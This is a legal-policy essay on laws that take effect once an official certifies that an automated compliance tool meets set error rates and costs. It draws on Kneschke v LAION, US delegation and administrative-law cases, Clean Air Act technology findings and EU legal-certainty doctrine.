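Some firms would resist a positive finding however cheap the tool was. Rozenshtein pointed out that compliance costs are negligible for the largest companies, which may object instead to what a rule makes them do. O'Keefe welcomed this, because cheap compliance would let people argue about whether a rule is worth having.

A trigger might have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million a year in foreign sales once the export rule applies. Even if the tool is free, the developer gains $20 million from each year without a finding. It has already lost the argument over the law, so it will spend its money arguing that a 1% miss rate is unproven. That will often be true, because proving it takes so many cases, so an official will find it hard to tell an honest objection from a delaying one.

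Officials also risk more blame for certifying a bad tool than for waiting. If the secretary certifies a bad tool, small firms complain and the errors become news, whereas the harm from waiting may never happen, or nobody may connect it with the missing finding. Even an official with no view on the law has reason to wait, unless the act includes a backstop date.

### Safeguards on the certifier

Secret test sets have the best record. Developers of face recognition send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs they have never seen and publishes each product's error rates by name. NIST reported in 2018 that the best software failed on 0.2% of database searches, down from 4% in 2014. A year later it reported that many products wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, a result that no vendor would have chosen to publish. NIST could test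 compliance tools the same way if it had cases to run them on. It could release each test set after replacing it, so that firms could challenge its findings.

Requiring two certifiers makes a lucky pass much rarer. If each ran its own 299-case test, the tool that misses 1.5% would pass both about once in 8,000 attempts. But a good tool that misses only 0.5% would pass both about 5% of the time, compared with 22% for a single test. It would be better to give the second certifier a different job, such as trying to fool the tool. The act should also require both approvals, since a vendor that needed only one would go to the more lenient certifier.

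Published evidence lets outsiders check the certifier's work. Cotra argues that evaluators who must explain their evidence and methods have to prove themselves to other scientists, which makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. The finding could come with the number of cases, the errors, the cases the tool declined to judge and a list of anything withheld. Trade secrets would still make full publication difficult, as METR's redactions show, but the official, at least, should see everything.

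Approvals should also expire quickly. METR began its official review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The EU AI Act lets certificates for high-risk systems last four or five years, which is far too long for a tool that judges new AI models. A certificate could lapse after six months, or sooner if the vendor changes the underlying model. The act that relies on certification would have to settle separately what happens to the law when the only certificate lapses.

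Penalties for misleading submissions work only if somebody finds out. In Illinois, a developer that makes prohibited false statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, or fails to obtain an audit, may have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's sales. Volkswagen cheated for years despite risking far more, and eventually paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in the United States. University researchers exposed the discrepancy in its cars' emissions by driving them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The equivalent for a compliance tool would be to have experts test by hand a random few of the models it had already cleared.

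## How courts treat findings about what technology can do

When an official finds that a tool works, a firm that doesn't want to comply can ask a court to overturn the finding. Judges have long handled such disputes over pollution controls and car safety. The judges in Kneschke v LAION, a German copyright case, had to consider whether software could do a compliance task. No official had made a finding, so they had to work out for themselves what software could do, and when.

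### Could software read an opt-out in 2021?

The photographer Robert Kneschke licensed a picture to a stock-photo agency, which put a watermarked preview on its website. LAION, the nonprofit whose case Ohm cites as evidence that compliance can be automated, downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021. Its software checked whether the picture matched an existing caption, and LAION then added the web address and caption to its public list. German law allows copying for this kind of automated analysis, called text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". A compliant dataset builder would have had to find and obey such clauses across billions of images.

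In LG Hamburg (2024), the regional court leaned towards treating plain language as machine-readable but left the opt-out question undecided, although Ohm presents it as having accepted plain language. The judges dismissed the claim because a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders can't opt out of, protected LAION. They acknowledged that their view of plain language was probably the minority one among legal writers. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs using state-of-the-art technology, and the judges thought this clearly included AI that understands text. But they added that whether an opt-out is machine-readable always depends on the technology available when the copying took place.

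On appeal in December 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court also ruled for LAION, but it decided the opt-out question against Kneschke. The law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains that software must be able to both capture the words of an opt-out and interpret them, so that it leaves the protected material alone. Capturing the words was easy because they were in the website's source code. But Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret them in the second half of 2021, and the judges noted that generative AI systems with that ability came out only at the end of 2022.

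According to heise online's *AI Training*, the judges also reasoned that a program able to compare pictures with captions would not necessarily be able to evaluate long terms of use. Anyone who treats a good score on one task as evidence about another makes the inference the judges refused to make.

Kneschke could have contested the date, because OpenAI had given selected developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, from 2020. To rely on GPT-3, he would have needed evidence of how well it interpreted terms of use, and perhaps also that a small nonprofit could have used it on billions of pages. A demonstration with a later model would not have helped. In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result if the copying had happened in 2025.

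The burden of proof mattered because nobody had established what the software of 2021 could do. LAION had to prove there was no valid opt-out, but Kneschke first had to set out that one existed and what form it took, including, where relevant, that it was machine-readable. The gap in the evidence therefore counted against him. He would have lost anyway because of the research exception, so the date and the burden settled only the opt-out question.

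Neither court set an acceptable error rate. On appeal LAION argued that software must find, understand and classify an opt-out without any risk of misinterpretation, a standard no tool could meet. The higher court required software that could interpret an opt-out but did not say how often it must do so correctly. If a tenth of LAION's 5.85 billion images carried an opt-out and software misread only 1% of those opt-outs, it would ignore nearly six million.

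Courts elsewhere have set different standards for machine-readable opt-outs. Keller reports that an Amsterdam court required that automated systems be able to detect and process an opt-out in practice. A Danish court accepted a scraping ban stated on a publicly accessible web page, which comes close to treating anything online as machine-readable.

Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026 without ruling. Presiding judge Thomas Koch said the court must refer open questions about the underlying EU directive to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. A few days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that a referral looked likely. The decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). This kind of appeal covers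 only errors of law, so the judges could change the test or the burden of proof but would not themselves investigate what software could do in 2021.

"Machine-readable" therefore works like an automatability trigger, except that no official announces when the condition is met. A plain-language opt-out starts to bind dataset builders once software can read it. In 2023 a photographer and a dataset builder would both have had to guess whether software could do so, and a court might have settled the question only years later. An official finding with a published date would have spared them the guesswork.

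### Why Congress may let a law wait for a finding

Opponents of a trigger could argue that Congress gives away its power under the US Constitution to make laws when it lets an official decide whether a law takes effect. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1892, in Field v. Clark. Congress had put sugar, coffee and some other goods on the duty-free list, but had told the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose tariffs on American goods he found "unequal and unreasonable". Importers argued that the president was making law. The Court held that Congress had made the law and that the president only determined whether the event on which it depended had happened. Lawyers call such a statute contingent legislation.

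J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928) is closer to the automatability trigger because the finding concerned costs. Congress had let the president adjust a tariff by up to half to offset the difference between the costs of producing a good in the United States and in the main competing country. After an investigation, President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow, and this is still the test.

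The test is easy to pass, but Congress failed it in Panama Refining v. Ryan (1935). The Court struck down the president's power to ban interstate shipments of oil produced in breach of state quotas, because Congress had not said when he should use it or required him to make any factual finding first. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause is much more specific, since it sets error rates and a price.

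Some justices would like a stricter test, but the Court did not adopt one in FCC v. Consumers' Research, decided in June 2025. The challengers objected to a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, because Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money without setting a maximum. The Court upheld the fund by six votes to three and declined to require a numerical limit. Even Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the dissent, had accepted in an earlier case that Congress may make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds. A federal trigger with clear conditions would therefore probably survive a similar challenge. Some state courts limit delegation more strictly under their own constitutions, which matters because the main American laws on frontier AI are state laws.

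Consumers' Research also bears on who may supply the evidence. The challengers argued that the commission had handed its power to a private company that projects how much money the fund needs. The Court disagreed, because the company only advises and the commission decides. The secretary of commerce could similarly use a private evaluator's results, but a statute that brought a law into force whenever a private company published a certain score would be more vulnerable to challenge.

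### What a judge checks

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, an American court asks whether a decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" rather than repeating the official's work. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) gives the standard account of this test. The agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its decision. The agency loses if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or offers an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

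The case arose because the Reagan administration had cancelled a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Car makers planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, which it had not discussed. The majority also said that an agency can't justify cancelling a rule simply by pointing to "substantial uncertainty". A secretary who revoked a finding because a tool's performance was uncertain would have to explain why the uncertainty justified revoking it.

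Courts do not require agencies to have perfect data. In FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021), a unanimous Court held that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies, and upheld a decision based on sparse evidence that the agency had openly discussed. In Baltimore Gas v. NRDC (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court wrote that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A secretary who explained a test's weaknesses and acted anyway would be in a fairly strong position in court.

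For 40 years, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) ended this, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court kept the usual deference to agencies on facts and policy, and recognised that Congress can still give an agency discretion by using words such as "reasonable". The table shows how this would probably divide the questions under the sample clause.

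| Question | Who would probably decide |
|---|---|
| Does a tool "exist" if only its maker has run it? | The court |
| Does the 1% limit apply to a test set or to use by firms? | The court |
| Does the $10,000 cap include staff time? | The court |
| Did the tool stay within the limit on the models tested? | The secretary, if the evidence reasonably supports the answer |
| How many test models are enough? | The secretary, within reason |

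O'Keefe and Frazier give the secretary "reasonable discretion", which might also cover some of the court's questions. But a secretary could run an excellent laboratory test and still lose in court because the judge read the 1% limit as applying to real use. A drafter can easily prevent this by answering the first three questions in the act.

Refusals are much harder to challenge. A court can order an agency to act only if the law requires a specific action, as the Supreme Court held in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004). The sample clause doesn't require the secretary to make a determination, so someone who wanted the law in force would have little basis to sue. If the clause required a regular report, like New Jersey's six-monthly report on smart guns, a court could order the secretary to issue it and then review the reasons in it, although it would rarely order the secretary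 to find that the technology worked.

### Predictions about cleaner engines

Congress forced the courts to examine a prediction about technology when it passed the Clean Air Amendments of 1970. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, which no production car could yet do. Car makers could ask for a one-year suspension if, among other conditions, they showed that effective technology was not available. Several applied in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused.

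In International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the EPA's decision back to the agency. The EPA had taken results from test cars and adjusted them using assumptions about factors such as the lead content of petrol and how quickly catalysts would wear out. It had not relied on cars that had already met the standard over their required lifetime. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had concluded that the technology was not yet available.

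The statute put the burden of proof on the car makers, but the court held that they had done enough to shift part of it to the EPA, which then had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. Under the same approach, once Kneschke had offered some evidence that machines could read the opt-out, the Hamburg judges might have required LAION, which knew its own software, to answer that evidence.

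The court also thought it would be worse for the EPA to wrongly refuse a suspension than to wrongly grant one, and this affected how much proof the court wanted. After a wrong refusal, a large manufacturer might be unable to sell its cars, with serious effects on jobs. The government might then relax the standard at the last minute, which would punish any company that had invested in meeting it. Wrongly granting a suspension would make the air somewhat dirtier for a year.

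A court reviewing a finding under the pathogen bill could use the same reasoning and reach the opposite result, because every dangerous model can be exported without restriction as long as the secretary wrongly withholds the finding. A legislature should state in the act which mistake it considers worse, because judges may otherwise decide for themselves.

After the ruling, the EPA granted the suspension and set weaker interim standards. Most new American cars had catalytic converters in the 1975 model year, but after further delays the original limits for the two pollutants didn't take effect until 1980 and 1981. The technology was close to ready, as the EPA had predicted, but it couldn't meet all the law's requirements on time. An official asked only whether the technology was "available" would have had trouble giving an accurate yes or no.

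### "Adequately demonstrated"

Another part of the Clean Air Act requires factories and power stations to match what the best system of emission reduction can achieve, if the EPA finds the system "adequately demonstrated" and takes its cost into account. This is the American test closest to a finding that a task can be automated, and courts have been interpreting it for half a century.

In Essex Chemical v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the appeals court said that an "adequately demonstrated" emission control system must be reasonably reliable and efficient and not exorbitantly costly, but need not already be in routine use. In Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the court allowed the EPA to project what existing technology would achieve, but not to engage in "crystal ball" inquiry. Under this standard, an official could probably project that a tool proven on 50 firms would work at 500, but would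 find it much harder to defend a projection that a tool no one has built will soon exist.

Portland Cement also limits secrecy. The EPA had not given manufacturers the details of its tests in time for them to respond, and the court objected to rules based on data "known only to the agency". This is a problem for certifiers that keep their test sets secret. A certifier could release each set after retiring it, but that would help only later challengers, so it could also let a challenger's experts see the current set under a confidentiality order.

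A few good results may not represent an industry. In National Lime Association v. EPA (1980), the court sent back limits on dust from lime kilns because the agency had not shown that plants throughout the industry could meet the limits under their own operating conditions. Results from a vendor's three best customers would raise the same doubt about whether a compliance task can be automated across an industry.

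Politics still affects whether an agency finds a technology "adequately demonstrated". In 2024 the EPA found that capturing 90% of a power station's carbon dioxide was adequately demonstrated, relying heavily on experience at Boundary Dam, a Canadian plant. In June 2025, under a new president, the agency proposed to find that it was not. Under FCC v. Fox (2009), an agency that contradicts its earlier factual findings must give a more detailed explanation than if it were starting afresh. This requirement slows a reversal but doesn't prevent it, so a law that depends on a finding could go in and out of force with elections.

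### Who loses when the evidence runs out

Suppose the secretary tests a tool on 100 covered models and it misses none. The test is too small to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, but it gives no reason to think the rate is above 1%. A finding that the tool meets a 1% limit would therefore fail if the government had to prove it with 95% confidence, but would stand if a developer had to prove that the tool exceeded the limit.

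An American court would not take either approach exactly. The developer would have to show that the secretary had acted unreasonably, and would probably ask why 100 cases were enough when that level of confidence requires 299. The secretary might still win if he or she had explained the choice, perhaps because no more test models existed, but would probably lose if he or she had not considered it, since the number of cases is an important aspect of the problem under State Farm. If the act required 95% confidence, the secretary would lose even with an explanation.

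A criminal prosecution or a negligence suit could raise the question again in a different form. Under an approved-tool safe harbour, an injured person might have to prove that a firm was careless even though it used a certified tool. The vendor and the firm would hold the evidence about the tool's mistakes, much as LAION was better placed than Kneschke to know what its software could do. A legislature could require the vendor to hand over its error logs, or make the firm prove that it used the tool as certified.

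### Legal certainty and delegation in the EU

EU courts start from different rules but ask similar questions about evidence. In Commission v Tetra Laval (2005), the Commission defended a merger ban that relied on predictions of how a packaging company would behave. The Court of Justice allowed the Commission some leeway in economic matters but held that judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. The court upheld the annulment of the ban.

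The Commission won a recent case over a platform's user count. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts heavier duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Stripchat, an adult entertainment site, reported about 31.8 million. The Commission found that Stripchat's owner, Technius, had wrongly subtracted visitors who left the site almost immediately, and put the true figure above 62 million. Technius argued that the data were unreliable and that the decision violated legal certainty. Beckmann (2026), citing the court's press release, reports that the EU's General Court dismissed the whole challenge on 14 October 2026, noting that the Commission had used the same source of data as the company.

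The Commission's estimate was nearly 40% above the threshold, so a moderate error would not have changed the result. The legislature had also set the threshold. A finding that a tool's error rate is 0.9%, against a limit of 1%, would have a smaller margin and probably would not rest on data that both sides already used.

Legal certainty means that people must be able to know what the law requires of them and plan accordingly. A law that begins on an unknown date can still provide legal certainty if the conditions are clear, the official publishes the finding, and firms have time to prepare. The sample clause gives firms one month, which is short for a small company that has to buy a tool and connect it to its records. The trigger that the Commission proposed for the AI Act in 2025 would have given them at least six months, but lawmakers replaced it with fixed dates.

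The EU treaties also limit what the legislature can delegate. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission may supplement or amend only the non-essential parts of a law, and the Court of Justice has held that political choices belong to the legislature. An EU law that took effect "once compliance is cheap and reliable" would leave the Commission to choose how many dangerous models a tool is allowed to miss and what small firms should pay. A court could well see those as political choices. If the act fixed the error rates and the price, the Commission would only have to establish whether a tool met them.

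The limits are tighter for bodies outside the EU's main institutions. In Meroni (1958), the Court refused to let private-law bodies exercise wide discretion on behalf of the authority that had created them. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to restrict short selling, because the legislature had defined that power closely and courts could review its use. An EU agency or private laboratory could therefore probably run the tests, as long as someone else decided what counts as a pass.

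### Three kinds of evidence in court

A court would almost certainly set aside a finding under the sample clause if the official based it on a task-exposure index that scores the task at 0.9. A developer's lawyers would argue that the score shows only that AI could help with the work, while the clause requires a system that exists and makes few mistakes. In the language of State Farm, there would be no rational connection between the score and the finding. The lawyers could add that different AI raters give different scores, that many ratings assume the technology of 2023, and that a rating based on hypothetical software is a crystal-ball inquiry.

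The result could be different if the legislature had written the index into the act, such as by having the law take effect when a named score passed 0.5. A judge would then have little to check beyond the arithmetic, because the legislature itself would have chosen the bad measure. But if a private researcher updated the index and the new score brought the law into force, firms could argue that Congress had let a private person decide when the law took effect. A statute that specified one edition of the index would avoid that argument but would tie the law to ratings that go out of date.

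A benchmark score would be better evidence, because it records work that a system has actually done and usually comes with a date and a named version of the model. Kneschke lacked that kind of evidence for 2021. The developer would probably challenge the score's relevance. A finding based on GDPval would depend on five tasks from compliance officers, which might not resemble the duty in the act, and on graders who compared documents without deciding whether either was lawful. Hamburg's judges would not assume that a system good at one task could do another, and the court in National Lime would ask whether the tasks represented the firms' conditions. A benchmark built for the duty would answer much of this, but its reference standard would still be open to attack, since a challenger could call an expert who disagreed with the official answers.

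A field trial with planted faults and a comparison with human assessors would be the hardest evidence to overturn. A developer could still argue that the trial firms were larger or better organised than others, so the certifier should include small firms and report their results separately. The developer could also demand to see data that the participants considered confidential. If the tool did better than the human assessors but missed more than 1% of faults, the developer would win under the wording of the act.

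Even a finding based on a good trial would become outdated. The developer could argue that the vendor had since changed the tool or that new models were unlike those in the trial. In the United States, the developer might have years to sue. Corner Post v. Board of Governors (2024) held that the usual six-year limit on challenges to federal agency decisions starts when the decision injures the company suing, so a company founded a decade after the finding could still challenge it. Congress can set a shorter limit, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which generally gives challengers 60 days. If it did so here, it would also need to let companies ask for a new finding when the tool or the models had changed.
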